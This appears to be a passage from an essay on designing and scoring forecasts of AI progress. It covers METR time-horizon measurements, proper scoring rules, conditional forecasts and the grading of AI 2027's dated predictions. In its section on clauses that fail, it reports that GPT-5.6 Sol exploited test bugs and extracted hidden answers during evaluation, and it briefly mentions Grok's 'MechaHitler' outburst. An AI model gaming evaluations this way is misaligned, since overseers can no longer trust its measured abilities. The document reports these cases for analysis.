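| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of 10 or more | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 52% |
| Ratio below 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 8% |
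| No usable ratio | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 36% |

METR might be unable to measure a model because the model has outgrown METR's tasks, which is more likely if progress is fast. A missing result would then be weak evidence for the hypothesis, although forecasters usually treat it as if nothing had happened. The author should say beforehand that it will count as weak evidence. Otherwise an enthusiast could later present the gap as proof that AI had become too good to measure, and a sceptic could dismiss it as a failed test.

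A more direct observable would be how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR estimated for Anthropic in November. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can see the conclusion but can't check how METR reached it, so the speed-up is a poor choice for settling a dispute unless both sides already trust METR.

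### Clauses that fail in practice

A published figure can change even when the model and the period it describes stay the same. The examples below come mostly from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) and a review of a forecasting survey by the research group Epoch AI.

| What changed | Figure | One reading | Another reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
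| The set of tasks | GPT-5's horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| The harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| A statistical correction | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | 14.5 hours | 12 hours |
| The treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours |
| A later update | Best score on OSWorld, a computer-use test, for 2025 | 66.3% | 72.6% |

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. A forecast that GPT-5 would reach three hours would have been wrong before this change and right after it. METR thought the new task set was better but said it probably measured a slightly different trend, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days instead of 165. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so a forecast about one of the other 19 would have had no new figure. The worked registration avoids part of this problem by requiring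 METR to measure both models the same way.

METR changed its harness at the same time. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed a threshold of two and a half hours with one harness and missed it with the other. The uncertainty ranges were wide enough that much of the gap may be noise, but a judge still needs one number. Using the higher figure or the average would be just as reasonable as using the lower one, provided the forecaster chooses before the figures exist. The ARC-AGI-3 forecast that came true with one harness and not the other had no clause on which result to use.

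Cheating had the largest effect. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or extracted hidden answers. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, so under the worked registration the judge would record "no usable ratio". Otherwise, the judge would use the lowest figure, under the clause on broken rules.

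A benchmark can also become useless before the deadline. METR's new task set was weeks old when METR called it "nearly saturated" in a progress report (METR, 2026). By May, METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Some prominent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still had no published time horizon.

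Cotra's forecast for 2026 ran into this problem. In January, her median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. If a work week means 40 hours, November's figure is near the top of her January range and far below her March guess. But METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the figure may not show whether either forecast was right.

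If a registration names a second benchmark as a fallback, it has to give that benchmark its own threshold and probabilities at the start. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance across many tests, but nobody can say exactly what score on that index equals ten times Astra's time horizon. Choosing the threshold and probabilities after the main benchmark fails would bring back the freedom that registration is meant to remove.

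### Surveys, scorecards and adversarial collaborations

In the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The organisers fixed the questions beforehand and published how each turned out. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company deleted that category, so the question had no answer. Another concerned RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, but the result used to settle it covered only five. A late update to the OSWorld benchmark raised the median forecaster's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

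The survey also shows that a precise question can fail to distinguish between rival views. Forecasters who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 performed about as well as those who expected it later. As Epoch AI points out, some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real abilities, not because they expect low scores. If they and an enthusiast predict the same high score, getting that score doesn't show whose view is right.

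A public scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, states in advance what would change its verdicts. It marks the prediction that open-source models would fade as wrong, but that verdict would be reopened if they fell more than about 18 months behind the best closed models for two generations in a row. This is a real commitment, since the gap was only three to six months when the scorecard came out. "Generation" still needs a definition, because companies now release models every few months. The scorecard appeared two years after the essay, so it commits the grader but can't make Aschenbrenner's original wording any clearer.

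In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose the questions together. They look for cruxes, observations that would bring their views closer if they occurred or failed to occur. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group gave a median 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12 percent. Both groups searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most.

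The two sides barely moved towards each other during the project. One of their best cruxes was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. This is partly because an observation must be more than 90 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to raise someone's probability of catastrophe from 0.12 percent to 10 percent. Few events before 2030 could be that informative about 2100. The exercise still produced a list of observations that both sides agreed in advance were relevant, which the dispute over "unfalsifiable doom" lacks.

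Individuals can do some of this alone. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt counted the shortfall as evidence against very fast progress, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate but not much faster. The test would have been stronger if an opponent had agreed to the 8-hour figure in January.

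### Objections to fixing the criteria

Fixed criteria can become outdated. Before publishing *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a group of researchers forecast how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Their median prediction was that this would pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The 7-minute threshold is no longer useful for tracking future progress, but crossing it early showed that the forecasters had expected progress to be too slow. A better design sets several thresholds with dates close together and adds new ones as models pass the old ones.

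Criteria do more harm when they become outdated before they are met, as happened with the Metaculus question that includes an old Atari game. The question's author could publish a new version, but should leave the original open until it resolves on its own terms. Silently replacing it would hide the fact that the original measured the wrong thing.

Forecasters may also neglect important signs in favor of ones that are easy to measure. Companies can train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so forecasters who rely on automatic scores will watch the abilities that improve fastest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with companies' internal data on real work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as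 Google's. Converting one measure into another adds error, but that alone probably doesn't explain such large gaps.

Registering a sign requires some way to judge whether it has appeared, however, and that can be a person's opinion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Somebody could register a probability that METR's staff will find at least one such design useful by the end of 2027. Opinions about usefulness are less precise than a time horizon, but they bear more directly on whether AI can do research.

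Developers can also train towards an indicator once it has been named. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range that mattered at the time, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. A company could buy training data for those skills, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. The post argues that companies already train for these skills for commercial reasons, so a rising horizon may reveal little about other work. It doesn't accuse them of doing so to improve their results on the chart.

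Keeping the tasks secret helps against memorised answers, but not against practice on similar problems. Whoever writes the registration can allow for that practice in the probabilities. In the worked example, suppose targeted training raised the chance of a tenfold ratio without automated research from 0.20 to 0.40. The likelihood ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and a positive result would raise a belief of 30 percent to 35 percent instead of 52. If that makes the indicator too weak to be worth watching, it is better to find out before the result is known. Adding a test on an unrelated kind of work, which developers had no reason to practise, would restore some of the indicator's value.

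Finally, forecasters can choose to register only safe predictions. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, notes that nearly all the hypotheses in psychology's published literature are supported, and argues that this is a problem because science progresses from being wrong. Someone forecasting AI progress could likewise build a perfect but uninformative record by predicting that next year's models will beat this year's on most benchmarks.

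A safe prediction is about equally likely under every rival hypothesis, so forecasters should state how probable theirs is under each one. They also have to show that opponents would have expected something else, most simply by asking them for their own numbers. For instance, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that the result wasn't surprising and that many people should have seen it coming. A dated forecast of 1.9 from the start of the year would have been a risky prediction, and readers could now credit the forecaster for it.

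## Scoring forecasts, including those whose condition never occurs

How much credit a forecaster deserves for a risky prediction depends on the probability they gave it. A scoring rule turns that probability and the outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasters who were never simply right or wrong. The two most common rules measure error, so lower scores are better. If *q* is the stated probability that an event will happen, then

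Brier score = (1 − *q*)² if it happens, *q*² if it doesn't

log loss = −ln *q* if it happens, −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't

For example, one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that AI will reach some milestone by a certain date, and another gives 10 percent. If AI doesn't reach it by then, the forecaster who said 10 percent scores better on both measures.

| Stated probability | Brier score, no event | Log loss, no event | Brier score, event | Log loss, event |
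| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. By their own lights, their expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on what they believe. The other term penalizes misreporting and disappears only if they state exactly what they believe. The expected log loss, −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), is also lowest at *q* = *p*. Statisticians call rules with this property "proper".

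Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the score were just the gap between the probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better, someone who believed an event was 70 percent likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain it would happen. Even under a proper rule, if only the best score wins money, a forecaster may do better by stating probabilities more extreme than they believe and hoping to get lucky.

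The Brier score and the log loss differ most on rare events. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it one chance in 100 gets a Brier score of 0.980, and someone who gave it one in 1,000 gets 0.998, which is barely worse. Their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9, and someone who called it impossible gets an infinite log loss. The choice of rule matters because people who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about small probabilities.

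### Scoring a timeline year by year

In the example, the missed date is only weak evidence that the forecaster who said 10 percent is better. That forecaster gave a miss a 90 percent chance and the other gave it 50 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8. Someone who had trusted them equally should now put 64 percent on the view of the forecaster who said 10 percent. The difference between their log losses, 0.59, is the natural logarithm of 1.8. Comparing two forecasters' log losses is therefore the same as comparing the probabilities they gave to what happened.

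We can start scoring a forecast about 2040 before then, because a timeline implies a chance that the event will happen in each year, provided it hasn't happened already. If one forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance every year and another gives 5 percent, their medians are about 3 and 13.5 years away. One year without AGI favours the 5 percent forecast by a ratio of 1.2, five years by 2.4, and ten years by 5.6. If AGI arrives, that year favours the 20 percent forecast by a ratio of 4, which cancels about eight years without AGI.

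Log losses suit this method because scoring each year separately and adding the results gives the same total as scoring the whole period at the end. Brier scores for "AGI by 2027", "AGI by 2028" and so on don't have this property. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, they count its absence in 2027 twice, so a long list of such scores can look like more evidence than it is.

### When the condition fails

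Many forecasts about AI have the form "if A, then B", such as "if spending on chips keeps growing, AGI will arrive by 2029". People can score the forecaster's probability of AGI only if spending keeps growing, because otherwise nobody sees what would have happened. Stating a condition in advance is more respectable than the "conditions were not met" defence that Tetlock's experts used after the fact, but it can still protect a forecaster from ever being proved wrong.

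If each condition has a 5 percent chance of occurring, someone who makes twenty conditional forecasts should expect one to be scored. If the conditions are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that none will be. A forecaster can also combine several likely conditions into an unlikely one. Five independent conditions that each have an 80 percent chance will all hold only 33 percent of the time.

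One response is to require the forecaster to state the probability of A as well, and to score all three possible outcomes. In the invented example below, two forecasters both give A a 5 percent chance. One gives B a 90 percent chance if A happens, and the other gives it a 10 percent chance.

| Outcome | Log loss, B likely | Log loss, B unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3.10 | 5.30 |
| A without B | 5.30 | 3.10 |
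| Not A | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If forecasters must also give a probability for the condition A, they all get a score whether or not A occurs, and a forecaster who relies on an unlikely condition has to state how unlikely it is. But if A doesn't occur, the log loss is −ln(1 − P(A)), which doesn't depend on B, the outcome forecast under that condition. Two forecasters who gave A the same probability then get the same score, even if they disagree completely about B.

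The Brier version, which adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, is misleading in a different way. If A fails, the score does depend on the forecast for B, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores best. A forecaster with no opinion about B therefore gets a slightly better score than one with an opinion, although nobody has learned anything about B.

### Conditional markets and causes

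Some prediction markets also let traders bet on whether B will happen if A does. A share pays $1 if B happens, but if A doesn't happen, the market cancels all trades and refunds everyone. The price should then approximate the probability of B given A. But a trader who thinks a 40-cent share is worth 60 cents expects to gain 20 cents if A happens and nothing if it doesn't. If A has a 5 percent chance, the expected gain is one cent per share, and the trader's money may be tied up for years. Prices can therefore stay wrong for a long time when A is unlikely.

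Even a correct price may not show what A would *cause*. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate even if they are sure mandates save lives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe and a mild epidemic are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe one would kill 500,000 people and the mild one 100,000. A mandate would cut deaths by 10 percent, and the government imposes it in 80 percent of severe epidemics and 20 percent of mild ones. The expected number of deaths is 378,000 with a mandate and 180,000 without one. Someone who read these forecasts as policy advice would reject a policy that saves lives. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this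 as an argument against conditional prediction markets.

Forecasts about pausing AI have the same problem. Governments are more likely to order a pause after something frightening has happened, so the probability of catastrophe given a pause could be higher than the probability without one, even if pausing makes catastrophe less likely.

### The AI Futures Project's conditional forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario AI 2027, regularly forecasts when AI will be able to take over AI research. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates now assumed AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. They admitted they had been unclear about this before. Their supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought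 much about the question, and some of them had been assuming no slowdown. They considered the conditional forecast more informative than one that also guessed how much people would slow AI down.

They announced the change openly and before the dates came due, so it isn't an excuse for a failed forecast, but it does make the older forecasts hard to score. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. If new laws delayed the automated coder until 2030, nobody could say whether the April forecast had already allowed for such laws.

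On 10 November the group published a much more aggressive forecast with a differently worded condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If the condition holds and no such AI exists by then, the ends of that range will receive Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.42.

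Less than three weeks later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Read literally, the August condition has failed, because Anthropic could have gone faster. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, by the group's own modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A delay of a few days is no reason to discard forecasts about the next several years, and the group hasn't suggested doing so.

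Whether the November condition has failed depends on who decides what "substantial" means. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is much smaller, partly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. A commenter on the post adds that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow the company further. Lifland's estimate covers only the training delay.

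A better approach is to move the deadline by the length of the delay, so that a forecast for the end of 2027 is scored on about 3 January 2028. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout the transition to automated research would delay full automation by about two weeks. If the two delays add up, the deadline moves to mid-January. Anyone who still blames Anthropic if the forecast hasn't come true by the summer of 2028 would have to explain why the estimate was wrong.

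Lifland's estimates are useful commitments because they were published before anyone knew whether the forecasts would fail. However, they come from the same forecasters who made the original predictions, so errors in their model could affect both. The group could strengthen these commitments by stating now how large a slowdown would void a forecast. Lifland estimates that a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for research would delay full automation by about two months. That seems small enough to handle by moving the deadline, but a pause of several years would be too long.

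The group is also campaigning to prevent the condition on which its forecasts depend. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible. It can do this honestly, just as a doctor can warn that a patient will die without treatment while hoping to treat the patient. But if the campaign succeeds, nobody will be able to score the forecasts, and the campaigners shouldn't count a slowdown as evidence that they were right about the dates.

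A slowdown could also make the group's record look worse than it deserves. If rapid progress frightens governments into acting, the no-slowdown condition will tend to fail in the cases where progress is fastest. The forecasts that people can score will then come disproportionately from cases where AI was developing slowly anyway, and the group will seem to have predicted progress that was too fast. The group could address this by also publishing unconditional dates and the probability of a slowdown. It has good reason to do so now that slowdowns are a current political issue.

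### Signposts that resolve soon

The simplest remedy is to score what a forecaster expects in the next few months. The August forecasts have already produced one bad score. Even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November, AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had reached that speedup. The forecast therefore gets a Brier score above 0.92 and a log loss above 3.2, far worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 that a 50 percent forecast would have received. The group couldn't blame this miss on a slowdown, because progress was faster than it expected. It acknowledged that the result was unlikely under its model and looked for the cause.

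The outcome is only an estimate, however. Mowshowitz reports that METR thought progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed only part of the increase to AI. If the true factor was 1.3, it was reasonable to give 1.7 a low probability.

Scoring signposts assumes that they are connected to the long-range question, but people often disagree about whether they are. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report is about automating AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this may happen soon but expect other obstacles afterwards, such as a lack of data from fields outside AI, and the report gives them no reason to change their minds about those.

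Forecasters in the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed did better on some kinds of signpost than others. Their median forecast for the 2025 score on the FrontierMath mathematics test was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. But they expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave chances of 60, 30 and 65 percent, respectively, that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and similar weapons, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score on these three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well may therefore still be poor at predicting AI's effects on the world.

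### Conditional trees and the value of information

If only a few signposts can be scored, people should choose the most informative ones. In *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability and estimated by how much. These answers form a tree in which each event makes extinction more or less likely.

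The researchers compared events by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether an event happens. A shocking event scores low if it almost certainly won't occur, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

The Brier score is one way to calculate this. An honest forecaster who gives an event probability *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), so someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance expects 0.16. In the invented example of an audit at a leading laboratory, the analyst's belief had a 28 percent chance of rising to 43 percent and a 72 percent chance of falling to 11 percent. The audit therefore lowers the expected score to 0.14, a reduction of about 13 percent in the analyst's uncertainty.

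McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated some of them, along with popular questions from forecasting sites. The table shows the average share of the uncertainty about extinction that the raters expected the answers to some of these questions to remove.

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
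| Will AI systems deprive many people in some country of assets, votes or free movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years before 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will a machine pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? | Forecasting site | 0.27% |
| Will a language model reach a set standard at chess? | Forecasting site | 0.00% |

Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. So people who follow AI on forecasting sites may be spending most of their attention on questions whose answers would hardly change their view of the danger. But even the best question removes only about 6 percent of the uncertainty, and it is about a disaster that people would want to be warned of beforehand.

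The method assumes that forecasters know how they would react to events that haven't happened. That is doubtful, because Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their minds far less after failed forecasts than their own probabilities required. The ratings also came from very few people, who were sceptical about extinction and made many of their judgements in under a minute. Experts who were worried about AI ranked some questions quite differently. The institute plans to check, starting in 2030, whether its forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

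Trees also don't solve the problem of conditions that never occur. They contain estimates such as "the probability of extinction if AI causes large-scale deaths", which nobody can score if those deaths don't happen. They are useful for choosing which questions to ask.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a way to score forecasters on questions that have no observable answer. Organisers divide good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everybody expects the others to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

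They tested this on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for a prize for accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

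The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to predict experts as to predict the truth. But everyone would soon see the answers to these questions, so the truth was an obvious target. It is a less obvious target when the question is about extinction by 2100, and participants may instead guess what the other group conventionally believes.

Reciprocal scoring also assumes that the other group has no shared bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Scoring people on how closely they matched superforecasters would have rewarded them for repeating that mistake. The choice of group can even determine which forecast scores best. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides' median probabilities of catastrophe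 differed by a factor of more than 100.

A forecaster who has found evidence that the other group has probably missed will score better by ignoring it. To address this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the evidence, the team will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time. Large teams don't help with confidential information from inside an AI company, which no outside team is likely to find.

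### Panels that judge what would have happened

The same method can estimate a policy's effects. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, if the government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. This wording avoids the problem with the mask mandate, because forecasters don't have to consider why a government adopted the policy. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

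That agreement didn't make the teams accurate. They also forecast deaths under the policies that occurred, the only forecasts anyone could check directly. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, and later research supported parts of it, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. But the teams ranked a strict three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

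Panels could similarly judge AI forecasts whose condition never occurs. Lifland's estimate of two to three days already judges what would have happened without Anthropic's delay, but he has a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project and some of its critics could jointly name two independent panels now. After each major slowdown, both panels would estimate how far it had moved the forecast dates, each rewarded for predicting the other's answer. This assumes that the panels understand what drives AI progress well enough to isolate the effect of one cause, and that companies give them the evidence they need.

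Such estimates will be least reliable for long slowdowns, because the panels would have to imagine years of research that nobody did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the benefits of methods like this may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. That range would be enough to score a forecast about 2027 after a delay of a few weeks, but not one about 2100.

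## Published AI scenarios and how their dated predictions were graded

People can grade forecasts for 2025 and most of 2026 without such panels, because the dates have passed and they can look up what happened. Many of these forecasts come from published scenarios, which describe one possible future as a story with dates and numbers. Graders disagree most about how to grade a prediction that comes true late.

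### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI surpasses people at everything. In one of its two endings, the race between the United States and China continues, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down. The table gives some of the dated predictions.

| Scenario date | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
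| Mid-2025 | AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, but few people use agents as personal assistants |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster, and the company is worth $1 trillion |
| Mid-2026 | China begins nationalising AI research and sends over 80% of its new AI chips to one site |
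| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30% in the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | A "superhuman coder" makes algorithms improve four times as fast |

The later predictions depend on a feedback loop in which AI that programs well speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, this leads to superintelligence by early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy by about 2029.

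The late-2026 predictions reach their deadline this month. The one about the stock market doesn't specify an index, so a grader will have to choose one after seeing how each index did.

### How the pace multiplier works

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's first grading of its own scenario, summarised the numerical predictions in one figure, the pace multiplier. In its simplest form,

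pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. Reality took about six months to cover what the scenario covered in two, a pace of roughly a third. (The group's own figure for valuation was 44 percent, so its calculation must have differed in some detail.)

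The group also uses the multiplier to move the scenario's later dates:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

In August, the AI Futures Project applied this calculation to the automated coder. It placed this milestone at the start of 2027 in the scenario and used a pace of 75 percent. That gives 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2027.58, or late July 2027. The table shows the results for other paces the group has reported.

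| Pace | Automated coder (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This simple calculation assumes that whatever slowed the first year will slow the later years by the same factor. It puts automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. In February the group doubted that assumption because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it chose later dates of mid-2028 for automated coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

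### The group's two gradings

In February 2026 the group put progress on the numerical predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The individual results varied widely.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
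| Lead of the top US company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72 percent when the group made its prediction, and by mid-2025 it had risen only about a fifth as much as predicted.

Six months later the group estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent as its main figure. Revenue helped raise the estimate. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026 and $55 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion by September.

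The group graded the story's descriptive sentences separately. In February it found most of them on pace, with verdicts such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate". It admitted that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario came out. A reader objected that the scenario predicted companies would update their models "frequently" without specifying how often. The clearest miss among the story's sentences in the February review was one about OpenBrain's lead that included a number.

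The scenario also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as the one with Bing's Sydney in 2023, unless users provoked them. When Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", the group called this a potential counterexample but couldn't decide whether it counted, because users' prompts had contributed. The exception for provoked behaviour was in the original text, so it wasn't an excuse added afterwards, but it was too vague to settle the case.

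The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", did worse. It described the Chinese government merging its AI companies' research and moving researchers to a secure site beside a nuclear power plant. In August the group called the section "more of a miss", because it would probably have heard if such events had happened, but added that there had probably been "some degree of AGI wakeup in China". The November essay in *Qiushi* could support that weaker claim, but it does not show that the government has nationalised anything. The prediction about 80 percent of new chips can be proved wrong, but almost any sign of official interest can fit the title "China Wakes Up".

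Even a numerical prediction can leave the grader a lot of discretion. The same section predicted that China's best company would be about six months behind. One published copy of the August grading gives the actual gap as four months and another gives it as seven, but the grade in both is "basically right".

### Choices that changed the grade

Several of the group's decisions affected the result, especially its choice of averaging method. The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group instead averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58 to 66 percent. If the seven computing predictions averaged exactly 100 percent, the other eight must have averaged about 53 percent.

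The group argued that computing power was less important because the main uncertainty is how capable AI will be with a given amount of it. That is a good reason, and the group published both results. The choice also didn't flatter the group, since it made the scenario look less accurate. But the lower figure agreed better with the longer timelines the group had adopted during 2025. Choosing the weights in April 2025 would have avoided the question of whether those timelines influenced the choice.

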